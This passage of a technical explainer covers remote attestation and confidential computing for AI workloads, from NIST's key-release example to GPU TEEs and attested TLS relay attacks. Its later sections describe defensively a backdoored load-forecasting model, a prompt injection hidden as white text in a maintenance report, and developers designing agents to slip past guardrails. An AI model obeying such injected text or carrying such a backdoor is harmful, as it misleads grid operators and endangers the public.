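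Collecting these values is ongoing work because every update to the kernel or the program changes the expected hash. The IETF is developing a common file format that suppliers could use to publish the values. In early 2026 the format was still a draft in its tenth revision, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

### NIST's example: releasing the key to an encrypted model

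*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) works through a complete example. It is a draft report, IR 8320E, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security guidance. The comment period ran until 13 July 2026, and NIST had not published a final version by August. Knoll works for Intel, and the example uses Intel's products throughout, though the draft states that other products could do the same job.

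The model is small and predicts a patient's risk of diabetes from eight values, such as age and blood glucose. It runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud in a confidential virtual machine that uses TDX. The verifier is Intel Trust Authority, an online attestation service. The relying party is a key broker, a program that decides whether to release the model's key, which a separate key management system stores. Before the model runs, an administrator encrypts it and gives the broker a policy for releasing the key. The release then takes five steps.

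1. The virtual machine creates a key pair and keeps the private key. It obtains a TDX quote and sends it to the Trust Authority with the public key.
2. The Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a signed token containing its findings and the public key.
3. The virtual machine sends the token to the key broker and asks for the model's key.
4. The broker compares the token with its policy. If everything matches, it asks the key management system, which applies a policy of its own. The broker encrypts the model's key with a temporary key, encrypts the temporary key with the virtual machine's public key, and sends both back.
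5. The virtual machine uses its private key to recover the temporary key, then the model's key, and finally decrypts the model.

In the demonstration, the virtual machine then runs the model on one sample patient, reports a high risk, and clears the decrypted model from memory. The provider carries the messages between the virtual machine and the two services but never sees the model's key.

The weak point of the demonstration is the policy. Bartock and colleagues write that a policy may require an approved version of the model and up-to-date firmware. They describe their sample policy as requiring TDX and current firmware, but the printed version sets the firmware check to "false" and contains no expected measurement. With that policy, the broker would release the key to any virtual machine with a valid TDX token, whatever software it was running. That may be acceptable in a demonstration,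 where they also store passwords in an unencrypted file and warn readers not to do the same. But the draft is meant as a blueprint, and a utility that copied the policy would be checking only the type of hardware.

### What happens if one file has changed

The grid operator could use the same arrangement, with a stricter policy and its own key broker on its premises. Suppose a rogue administrator at the cloud provider changes one file in the forecasting program to lower the evening forecast by 100 MW. The hash tree covers the disk that holds the file, so the administrator rebuilds the tree to match.

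| Step | Nothing altered | One program file altered |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The operator encrypts the weights and gives the broker the expected measurements and minimum firmware version | The same |
| Launch | The registers reach their expected values | The top of the hash tree changes, so a register ends at a different value |
| Report | The hardware signs the values, the nonce and the public key | The hardware signs the different value, and the signature is valid |
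| Verification | The verifier issues a token | The verifier still issues a token, because the hardware is genuine |
| Key release | Every value matches, and the broker sends the key | One value differs, and the broker refuses |
| Use | The virtual machine decrypts the weights and forecasts the load | The weights stay encrypted, and there is no forecast |

The signature is valid in both cases, because it shows only that the hardware produced the report. The comparison with the expected value reveals the change. An operator could also give the expected values to the verifier, which would refuse the token one step earlier. Either way, the tampering fails, but the control room has no forecast from this server until someone restores the file.

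If the administrator changes the file without rebuilding the tree, the registers still match and the broker sends the key. When the kernel reads the changed block, the block does not match its hash, so the kernel returns an error instead of running the altered program.

If the altered file instead holds the encrypted weights, the operator might have stored it outside the measured disk so that it can update the model without changing the expected values. All the measurements then match, and the broker releases the key. Encryption that includes an authentication code would expose the change during decryption. Without such a code, the model might produce forecasts from partly garbled weights. The operator can also put a hash of the correct weights on the measured disk and have the program check the weights against it.

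Attestation does not detect the change if the file is in an unmeasured container, or if the attacker altered it on the operator's build server before the operator calculated the expected value. In the second case, the broker would refuse the unaltered program and accept the altered one.

Attestation may also miss a change made after start-up. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running forecasting program and changes its instructions in memory, the launch measurement stays the same. An hourly report would confirm that the virtual machine is still in a TEE and show any new entries in the registers, but it would not measure the program again. AI accelerators also need their own attestation reports.

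### Retiring vulnerable firmware

A manufacturer that fixes a flaw in its firmware can publish the new version but cannot install it on a cloud provider's servers. A server with the old firmware still works and still signs reports that chain to the manufacturer's root certificate, so the verifier has to be able to tell the versions apart.

On AMD chips, each firmware component, such as the security processor's operating system or the processor's microcode, has a security version number. The chip derives the signing key from these numbers and its unique secret, so every combination of versions has a different key and certificate. Firmware can compute the keys for its own version and all earlier ones, but not later ones. If version 9 fixes a flaw in version 8, an attacker who takes over version 8 cannot sign a report as version 9.

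Retiring version 8 is then up to the verifier. Someone at the grid operator has to follow the manufacturer's security notices, raise the minimum version in the policy to 9, and obtain the certificates for the new keys. From then on the verifier rejects reports from version 8, even though their signatures are valid.

An AMD report contains several version numbers with different meanings. A provider can install new firmware provisionally and return to the old version if the new one causes trouble. Once the provider commits to the new version, the firmware rejects anything older. Powell therefore treats the current version as informational and tells customers to check the committed one. The provider can also have the firmware sign with an older version's key for a while, to give customers time to fetch the new certificates. A verifier that checked only this older, reported version might refuse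 a server that already had the fix.

The report also includes the firmware version the virtual machine started on, because AMD lets providers replace firmware while virtual machines are running. If the operator's virtual machine started on version 8, an attacker may have copied its keys before the update. The safest response is to restart it on version 9, repeat the attestation and replace every key it held before the restart. The new keys protect future data, but not weights that someone has already copied.

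Moving a virtual machine to another server raises the same problem, since the new server may have older firmware. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) checks AMD's design with a mathematical model and proposes changes that would let third parties detect a move to a vulnerable server.

If the operator raises the minimum before the provider has updated its servers, the broker will refuse to release the key at the next restart, and the control room will lose its forecast. But until the operator raises it, it keeps sending its weights to machines with a known flaw. An operator can more safely raise the minimum early if it has servers at two providers or a simpler forecasting model on its own premises.

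## Extending the protection to AI accelerators

The grid operator's load forecast could run on an ordinary processor, but the language model that answers the control room's questions needs a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, and on most servers it connects to the processor over PCIe, the standard link for add-in hardware. The confidential virtual machine has to send the model's weights and the prompt across that link. An ordinary GPU would hold both unencrypted, and the host could read them with the usual debugging and management tools.

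Like the provider's network equipment, a GPU can access only the virtual machine's shared pages, which the hypervisor can also access. The GPU therefore needs its own TEE and an encrypted connection to the virtual machine's TEE through this untrusted memory.

### From the prompt to the answer

Suppose someone in the control room asks why the model recommends having an extra gas plant on standby at 18:00. Before the virtual machine passes the question on, it must verify that the receiving device is a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

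NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, builds a secret key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The GPU's driver, which runs in the virtual machine, then opens a session using SPDM, an industry standard for identifying devices and agreeing on keys. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the check that follows. Software in the virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns the nonce and its measurements, signed with a key whose certificates lead back to NVIDIA. The software then checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates and that the measurements match NVIDIA's published values for that driver and firmware.

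The driver and the GPU agree on a session key by Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret while sending each other only public numbers. In a toy example, both know 5 and 23. The driver picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder of 5<sup>6</sup> divided by 23, which is 8. The GPU picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5<sup>15</sup> divided by 23, which is 19. The driver then computes 19<sup>6</sup> and the GPU 8<sup>15</sup>, and both get a remainder of 2, the shared secret. The host sees only the 8 and the 19, and with numbers of realistic size it could not work out the secret from them. It could still try to impersonate each side to the other and agree on a separate key with each, so the GPU also signs its part of the exchange.

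The virtual machine can now send the question. The driver encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer, shared memory that holds data in transit between the two TEEs (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The GPU's copy engine, the circuit that moves data in and out, fetches the encrypted question and decrypts it. The answer returns by the same route.

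The link uses AES-GCM, a cipher mode with two protections that the processor's memory encryption usually lacks. Each message carries an authentication code, so the GPU rejects altered data. The encryption also depends on a message counter, so the same question looks different each time it is sent. Both ends keep their own count. If the host records message 41 and resends it when the GPU's count has reached 58, the GPU decrypts it as message 58, the authentication code does not match, and the transfer fails. The link therefore guarantees freshness even against someone who taps the wires, which neither TDX nor SEV-SNP does for the processor's memory.

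Inside the GPU, access rules rather than encryption protect the weights, the prompt and the unfinished answer. In confidential mode, the GPU disables its debugging port and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health data. It also turns off performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. On data-centre models such as the H100, the memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, so the circuit board has no memory wires for a technician to tap. NVIDIA's threat model includes "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

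Developers can choose a mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. The operator should refuse to release a key to a GPU in that mode, as it would for a virtual machine with debugging enabled.

### What each generation encrypts

A model that is too large for one GPU has to run on several. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, needs 397 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, while an H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes. The GPUs exchange intermediate results, which depend on the prompt and the weights, over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The protection of this link has changed most between NVIDIA's GPU generations.

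| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data in GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind access rules | Unencrypted, behind access rules | Protected, but NVIDIA's product page does not mention encryption |
| Most GPUs in one protected group | 8 | 8 | 72 |

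The entries for Hopper and Blackwell follow Nertney and Mandakolathur. For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every link in the rack.

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption on Hopper to make its eight-GPU mode faster. All eight GPUs belong to the same virtual machine, so other tenants have no access to the link, but someone who could tap it inside the server would see unencrypted data. Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt the link at nearly full speed, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

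Confidential computing is no longer limited to a single GPU. NVIDIA's first general release, for the H100, had that limit. NVIDIA then added an eight-GPU mode for Hopper, but the limit returned for a time with Blackwell. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list the B200 with a single GPU only, although the company's white paper from the same month described an eight-GPU mode. A later driver added the missing support, and in 2026 NVIDIA listed both the B200 and the B300 with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink.

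A buyer has to check the processor as well as the GPU. For confidential computing, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs depend on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with the equivalent feature. NVIDIA also sells Blackwell GPUs with its own Grace processor, but its comparison table lists confidential computing as unavailable for Grace. Grace's successor, Vera, supports it. NVIDIA and Oracle say that Vera Rubin racks are already for rent on Oracle's cloud, though a customer would still need to confirm that the provider offers the confidential mode.

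### Native support and bridging

Not every accelerator has a TEE. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes two designs, one for accelerators with their own protection and one for those without. The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the links between multiple accelerators.

An accelerator with native support isolates its memory, decrypts data itself and produces its own attestation report. In the stricter version of this design, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights and prompts. Programs on the processor pass along only encrypted data, so the trusted computing base for confidentiality excludes the processor and its software. It includes the accelerator, its firmware, the code running on it and the system that releases the key.

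The other version uses two TEEs. A confidential virtual machine decrypts the data, re-encrypts it and sends it to the accelerator. NVIDIA's bounce buffers work this way. The trusted computing base then also includes the processor, its firmware, and the operating system and driver inside the virtual machine. But this version lets ordinary software prepare the data, which the grid operator needs because its programs have to combine meter readings and weather forecasts before the model can use them.

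Bridging connects an accelerator that has no TEE to a TEE on the processor. The processor or the hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the enclave, for example by letting only certain processor cores access it. If the hypervisor enforces this restriction, the customer has to trust the hypervisor again. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine can serve as the TEE, with the accelerator assigned to it. This needs no special arrangement, but it adds the virtual machine's operating system and all its services to the trusted computing base.

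Either way, the data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". They say the accelerator still needs memory encryption, isolation and a way to disable debugging. Bridging might keep out another tenant or an intruder in the host's operating system, but it offers much less protection against a technician who can tap the PCIe connection.

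### Tying the two reports together

With two TEEs, the operator receives two attestation reports, and both can be genuine without describing the same machine. Suppose a rogue administrator starts the operator's virtual machine correctly but connects it to a GPU with confidential mode switched off. The administrator also has a properly protected GPU in another server. When the verifier requests GPU evidence, the administrator forwards the request to the protected GPU and returns its report. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the administrator forwards it with the request. A verifier that checked the two reports separately would accept both, and the broker would release the key to a machine whose GPU the host can read.

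Composite attestation prevents this by checking the processor and GPU evidence together and confirming that both devices belong to one system. The virtual machine collects the GPU's report through its own driver, over the session that will carry the data. It can then put a hash of the GPU's evidence in the report data field of its own report, so the processor's signature covers both. If the administrator relayed the entire session to the distant GPU, only that GPU would have the session key, and the unprotected one could not decrypt the data.

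In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the Greek security firm CENSUS describes trying to establish such a connection on an early-access Google Cloud server with an Intel processor, TDX and an H100. Intel's attestation service offered a combined check of the virtual machine and the GPU, but compatibility problems prevented it from working on Google Cloud.

CENSUS therefore linked the evidence by hand. Its program in the virtual machine created a certificate and put a hash of it into the TDX quote, together with the customer's nonce. After checking the quote, the customer connected to the program and confirmed that its certificate matched the hash. The program then checked that the GPU was in confidential mode and not in development mode, obtained the GPU's evidence and returned it over that connection. The customer checked NVIDIA's verdict before sending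 the workload over the same connection.

This worked, but CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the firmware on the GPU and not the driver in the virtual machine. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange or the encryption while the GPU's report still showed no problem. The processor's measurements therefore have to cover the driver, for instance through the hash tree that protects the operator's disk. CENSUS also found and reported a bug in Intel's attestation service, and it advises customers to compare the service's token with the original quote. The virtual machine crashed with a newer driver than the deployment guide specified, so an operator should test each update on a spare server first.

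NVIDIA has since documented that its attestation service verifies the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes using this composite attestation before a key broker releases a model's key. This gives customers another way to run a combined check, but it does not show that the Intel service now works on Google Cloud. The gap around the driver follows from the design, so customers still have to measure the driver themselves.

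Verification tools were still incomplete in 2026. Schambach and colleagues found that Trustee, an open-source verifier, did not recognise all of the H200's measurements. They skipped the unknown ones, which is reasonable in a speed test but would leave part of the GPU's state unchecked in a control room. Composite attestation also depends on the processor's signing key remaining secret. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted such keys, which let them pair forged processor evidence with a genuine GPU report.

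### What the protection costs

Published figures for the loss of speed range from about 1% to over 70%, depending mainly on how much work the GPU does between transfers.

At the high end, Schambach and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on one H200 with TDX and on an unprotected virtual machine and GPU. They used batches of 1 to 64 requests, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The protection lengthened the gap between successive tokens by 35% to 74%, with generally smaller increases for larger batches. It lengthened the wait for the first token by 11% to 38%, with smaller increases for longer prompts. The overhead that the paper calls "negligible" is what the EnclaveX software adds to a virtual machine and GPU already in confidential mode.

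NVIDIA measured much smaller losses in 2026. Qwen3.5-397B, running on a B300 server with TDX, lost 1.0% to 7.5% of its throughput when handling 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, while its 14 measurements average about 96%.

Most of the difference probably comes from fixed delays. Each time the processor gives the GPU work, the two have to encrypt, copy and check data. If that adds 2 milliseconds to a 4-millisecond step, the step takes 50% longer, but a 40-millisecond step takes only 5% longer. A larger model and bigger batches both make each step longer. NVIDIA also used newer GPUs and software that it had helped adapt to confidential mode, so the two tests do not show how much each factor contributed.

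Removing the bounce buffer could also reduce overhead. Newer standards let a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, which avoids the extra copying. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary hardware, but Schambach and colleagues reported in 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support the feature.

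Control-room staff ask one question at a time, so with a small model the operator would see a slowdown near the largest in the EnclaveX results. An answer that normally took 2 seconds would take about 3.5. Staff could tolerate that, and the slowdown would hardly affect a forecast that runs every few minutes. Attestation adds little delay, since checking the processor and GPU together took about 1.2 seconds when the verifier ran on the same server.

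Idle hardware may cost the operator more. NVIDIA's current modes assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine, and CENSUS could not activate the feature that divides an H100 among several virtual machines. For confidential containers, NVIDIA requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. A utility with a small model could end up renting eight GPUs to use one, unless its provider has servers with a single GPU.

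### Substations and treatment plants

Some models have to run close to the equipment, because pumps and breakers must respond without the delay of reaching a distant data centre and must keep working if the connection fails. The computers there are often small, and an intruder has more time alone with the hardware at an unstaffed substation than in a guarded data centre.

NVIDIA's protected products are mostly servers. *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* gives a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs as an example for on-premises use. That would suit the grid operator's own server room better than a cabinet at a substation. The machine in the EnclaveX tests is sold as an "IoT SuperServer", but its two processors can draw up to 500 watts each. The DGX Spark, a desktop-sized computer with a Blackwell GPU, does not support confidential computing, according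 to an answer in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

A small predictive model, like those at K-water's plants, could run without a GPU, in a confidential virtual machine on a compact server with an Intel processor that supports TDX or an AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. Many industrial controllers use simpler chips that support neither. On those, a TPM and secure boot can still protect the start-up software, but they don't hide the model in memory.

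That may be an acceptable compromise for a water plant. Few people would gain much from stealing a dosing model, but an altered one could put too much chlorine in the water. Measured boot with remote attestation would reveal a replaced program at the next start but not a later change in memory, so the plant would still need fixed dose limits that the model cannot override.

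## The difference between the right model and a model that behaves well

Attestation can show a water plant's operators that their dosing program is the approved one, but not whether that program doses correctly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes this distinction for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. If the agency consistently applies a poorly trained model, the scores are poor but the attestation is still valid. Likewise, a poorly trained load forecasting model can pass attestation and still produce poor forecasts.

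### Four claims about one forecast

Suppose the grid operator's system forecasts an evening peak of 9,900 MW. People could make four claims about that number, and attestation supports them to different degrees.

| Claim | Does attestation support it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| This code ran | Mostly: an ordinary report shows that the machine loaded the code | The measurements cover the program, the expected values are right and the signing key is still secret |
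| The program used these weights | Only with an extra check | The measured program hashes the decrypted weights and compares or reports the result |
| This output came from them | Only with a signed record for each output | The program puts hashes of the input, weights and output in the report data, and no intruder has taken it over |
| This output is sound | No | Someone has to test the model and compare its forecasts with other evidence |

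An intruder who exploits a flaw in the running software could swap the weights after the measurement, or send the request to a weaker model on the same machine. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, EVOLVE, that would reveal this. It rewrites the AI program so that nearly every write to memory, and every jump to an address computed at run time, first goes through a monitor in the virtual firmware. The monitor checks whether the write or jump belongs to the model the user asked for, and sets a flag to zero if it doesn't. The flags go into the attestation report with measurements of the input and output, so the user can tell whether anything interfered with the answer.

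Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks, but the largest increase was under 2 milliseconds. The prototype's models take up at most 29 megabytes and run without an operating system. EVOLVE does not yet work with GPUs, because the monitor cannot track what a GPU writes to its own memory. EVOLVE might one day suit the load forecast, but it cannot yet handle the control room's language model.

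### When the right model gives the wrong answer

An attacker can poison a model before anyone measures it. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations by training a backdoor into models that forecast the output of solar panels and other small generators. A backdoored model forecasts normally until a certain pattern appears in its input. On one test network, its mean squared error on normal inputs was 0.050, against 0.046 for a clean model. When the pattern appeared, dispatch based on its forecasts cost on average 18.5% more than the best possible dispatch, compared with 1.3% more for a clean model. Two anomaly detectors were barely better than chance at spotting the poisoned data. However, the attacker needs to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

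If the grid operator approves a compromised model, the key broker will refuse a clean one, just as with a program altered on the build server. Attesting the training as well would help with the investigation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built EVOLVE, describes a system for this, tested on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The TEE signs a statement that a model came from a particular dataset and training setup. The signature is still valid if the dataset is poisoned, but once someone finds the bad data, the operator can identify every model trained on it using these statements.

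An attacker can also leave the model alone and falsify the data it reads. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity from data integrity. Computational integrity means that the claimed program produced the output from the claimed input, and data integrity means that the data came from the claimed source. Neither shows that the source's data is correct. If someone tampers with the sensor in a meter that signs its readings, the signature still proves which meter sent them, but the readings may be wrong.

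*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers attackers who mislead a load forecast by altering public inputs such as weather data, without knowing the model's internal workings. One degree can mean about 100 MW of demand at a utility like Santee Cooper, so a weather feed that was one degree too warm on a cold evening could do as much harm as the altered program file in the earlier example. Every attestation measurement would still match. Comparing several weather services would be a better defence here than attestation.

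A model can also become less accurate without any change to its file. If many customers install solar panels or a large data centre opens, demand no longer follows the patterns in the training data. Even if the average error grows from 180 MW to 300 MW, the hash stays the same, so attestation still succeeds. The operator will notice the drift only by comparing forecasts with actual demand.

The language model has a further weakness, because it receives instructions and information in the same stream of text. A contractor's maintenance report might contain invisible white text with instructions to recommend less reserve, an attack called prompt injection. The TEE would still hide the report from the host and run the approved model on it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a TEE "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given" and that attestation cannot verify an agent's intent.

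Checking more of the agent's setup does not solve this. In a simulation, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions before the agent runs, and blocks the agent if any of them differ. The contractor's report would still get through because it is ordinary input. Bicakci suggests reducing each document to its visible text, flagging phrases that look like instructions and recording what the software removed, but acknowledges that no filter can anticipate every way of hiding text.

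Another approach is to watch what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that gives each agent a list of permitted files, network addresses and tools, and monitors its actions. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack they tried, with a median delay under a second. The permission lists alone caught 75% of attacks, and detecting the rest required a list of known attack patterns.

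Such limits could stop the operator's model from sending grid data to a stranger, but not from giving bad advice, since it can recommend too little reserve without using a forbidden file or tool. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) also warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that steps that are each permitted can together have an effect nobody approved.

The model's answers may also depend on documents that change after launch. Many language models use retrieval, in which software searches a database for each question and adds the results to the prompt. Staff may update a database of outage notices several times a day, so a hash taken in the morning could be out of date by noon. If the database is stored on the host's disk, someone could also alter a record after the measurement.

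PAL\*M deals with this problem for training and test data by hashing each record when the program reads it. It multiplies the hashes so that the reading order does not affect the result. In a toy version that keeps only the remainder after division by 11, three records with hashes 3, 5 and 7 give 6 in any order, because 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. Changing the 5 to a 4 makes the result 7. Real hashing took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. The operator could use a similar method to sign a record of the documents the model read for each answer. Investigators could then see which outage notices the model had read, but not whether the notices were true.

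### Signing a test score

A hash doesn't show how good a model is, but a TEE can run a test and sign the score together with the model's hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for cases where the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. Both send their files encrypted to the TEE, so the developer never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the weights. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, test code and test data. It publishes the statement in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the weights match the logged hash and signs each answer together with the score.

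The prototype ran a small language model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure matches the cost ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave.

TEEs on GPUs have since removed most of this overhead. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that measuring and signing a language model's test results with PAL\*M made the test take 0.1% to 11% longer than it did in the same TEE without these steps. Signing individual answers is slower if the system has to hash the whole model first. One question took 43 seconds instead of 15, while a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227.

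With a signed score, the operator could show a regulator that its model had an average error of 1.8% on last winter's data. That would prevent a supplier from inventing results or testing one model and delivering another. The score would not reveal a backdoor like the one Chen and colleagues built, because the test data would probably not contain the trigger. It is also a poor guide to the model's accuracy next winter if demand has changed.

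### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that break its rules. Customers of an online agent usually have to take the developer's word that one is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system that provides evidence that the guardrail is running while keeping the agent private.

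The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts it in a TEE, which measures both. The private agent, including its prompts, loads afterwards and is not measured. All its model calls go through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE can sign a document containing the measurement and a hash of the answer. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public source code and compares it with the one in the signed document.

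Jin and colleagues tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. In their tests, the check caught every attempt to change the guardrail's code, the signed document or the answer. Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and each signature took about 100 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server they could have used without an enclave, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

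The guardrail can still make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source code and design an agent that gets past the guardrail, or exploit a flaw in the wrapper to avoid it altogether. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. The language model in their tests ran on an outside company's servers, so the measurement did not cover its weights. Their chat demonstration also signed only the answer, so the signature did not show which question the agent had answered.

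For the grid operator, a guardrail could be a simple numerical rule, such as rejecting any dispatch suggestion with less than 500 MW of reserve. Such a rule is much easier to check than a program that judges whether text is harmful, and attestation could show that it ran on every suggestion. But if the rule calculates the reserve from the model's own demand forecast, and that forecast is 100 MW too low, a suggestion with only 400 MW of real reserve would pass. The rule therefore needs a separate estimate of demand.

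### Who approves the next version

If the operator retrains its forecasting model every month, each new version has a new hash and no test score. The key broker rejects it until someone adds the hash to the policy. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore decide which model the control room relies on. A rogue employee could approve a poisoned model, and every later attestation would succeed.

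Bicakci proposes a signed public list of the approved hashes for the model, its instructions and its supporting software, kept in a log that people can add to but cannot secretly edit. An organisation that both runs the model and keeps the list has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator or another independent body to keep it. A grid operator that updates its software often might find this too slow. It could at least require someone other than the model's developers to test each version and sign its hash. The tester should compare the new and old models on the same recent data, including the coldest evenings, when errors do the most harm.

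The operator also has to decide how long an old model's hash remains valid. Keeping it valid lets staff return to the previous model if the new one performs badly, but it lets a rogue administrator start an old version with a known flaw. The operator could let the old approval expire after a few weeks. An expiry date on the current model's approval would force someone to check regularly for drift.

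The approval record should include the hash, the test results, the training data, the date and the name of the person who approved the model. The operator also has to keep the model files, because nobody can recreate a model from its hash. For individual outputs, Bicakci's design produces a signed and dated record that links the input, the model and the answer. Investigators could use these records to establish which model produced a bad forecast and from what data.

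The operator could not approve each hash by hand for a model that adjusts its weights every few minutes, but could approve the training procedure instead. PAL\*M can sign a statement that new weights came from a particular earlier model, dataset and settings. This added at most 2.3% to training time when Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three language models. The broker could then accept any version with such a statement and a good enough signed score. But no person would check a new version before it was used, so poisoned data that did not lower the score could affect the control room's forecasts within minutes.

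## Whom the user must still trust

Even if the grid operator has tested its model, approved the right hash and written a strict policy for its key broker, it still depends on parties it cannot fully check. The machine that receives its data may not be the one it intended. The cloud provider writes some of the software that attestation measures, and the chip maker holds the keys that every attestation report depends on.

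### The machine that answers

Most secure connections on the internet use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which begins with a handshake. The client and server agree on a shared secret by Diffie-Hellman exchange and derive their encryption keys from it. The server also sends a certificate for its name, such as a bank's web address, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. This lets the client verify whose server it has reached, but not what software is running there.

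Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the connection, so the client can check the software before it sends any data. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two such designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both send the attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client learns what the software is but no longer checks whose server it is on. This allows what the researchers call a diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

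Suppose an attacker keeps a server in a warehouse, with equipment attached to read its memory. A rogue administrator could copy the grid operator's unencrypted start-up program and run it in a genuine TEE on that server. The attacker then reroutes the operator's connection there. The measurements match and the signature is valid, so the key broker releases the key to the weights, and the control room starts sending grid data to the warehouse. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could be used to attack every attested TLS connection.

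According to a talk at FOSDEM (2026), a software conference, diversion is possible because no certificate authority confirms the server's identity and the measurements do not include its network name. A client can largely close this gap by requiring an ordinary certificate as well as the attestation report, provided the host cannot obtain the certificate's private key.

A relay attack is harder to prevent. Here the genuine machine produces the attestation report, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied designs in which the server produces its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for possible attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None prevented relay attacks, but some are much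 easier to attack than others, depending on what the server puts in the report data field.

| Content of the report data | What a relay attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Only the client's random number | A way to forward the number to a genuine machine and pass its report back |
| The client's number and the server's public key | The matching private key, which should never leave the TEE |
| A value derived from the key that encrypts the data, available only after the handshake | No known attack as of April 2026 |

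Evidence sent during the handshake cannot contain a value derived from that key. Both sides compute the key from the shared secret and a hash of the handshake messages, up to the server's last one. The evidence travels in one of those messages, so neither side can compute the key until the server has sent the evidence. This evidence can be tied at most to an earlier key, which encrypts only the rest of the handshake.

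### Which systems the flaw affects

The researchers found the flaw in Edgeless Systems' Contrast and in Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on confidential virtual machines. They also found it in the system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp and in a sample program from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. They first informed a vendor in October 2025.

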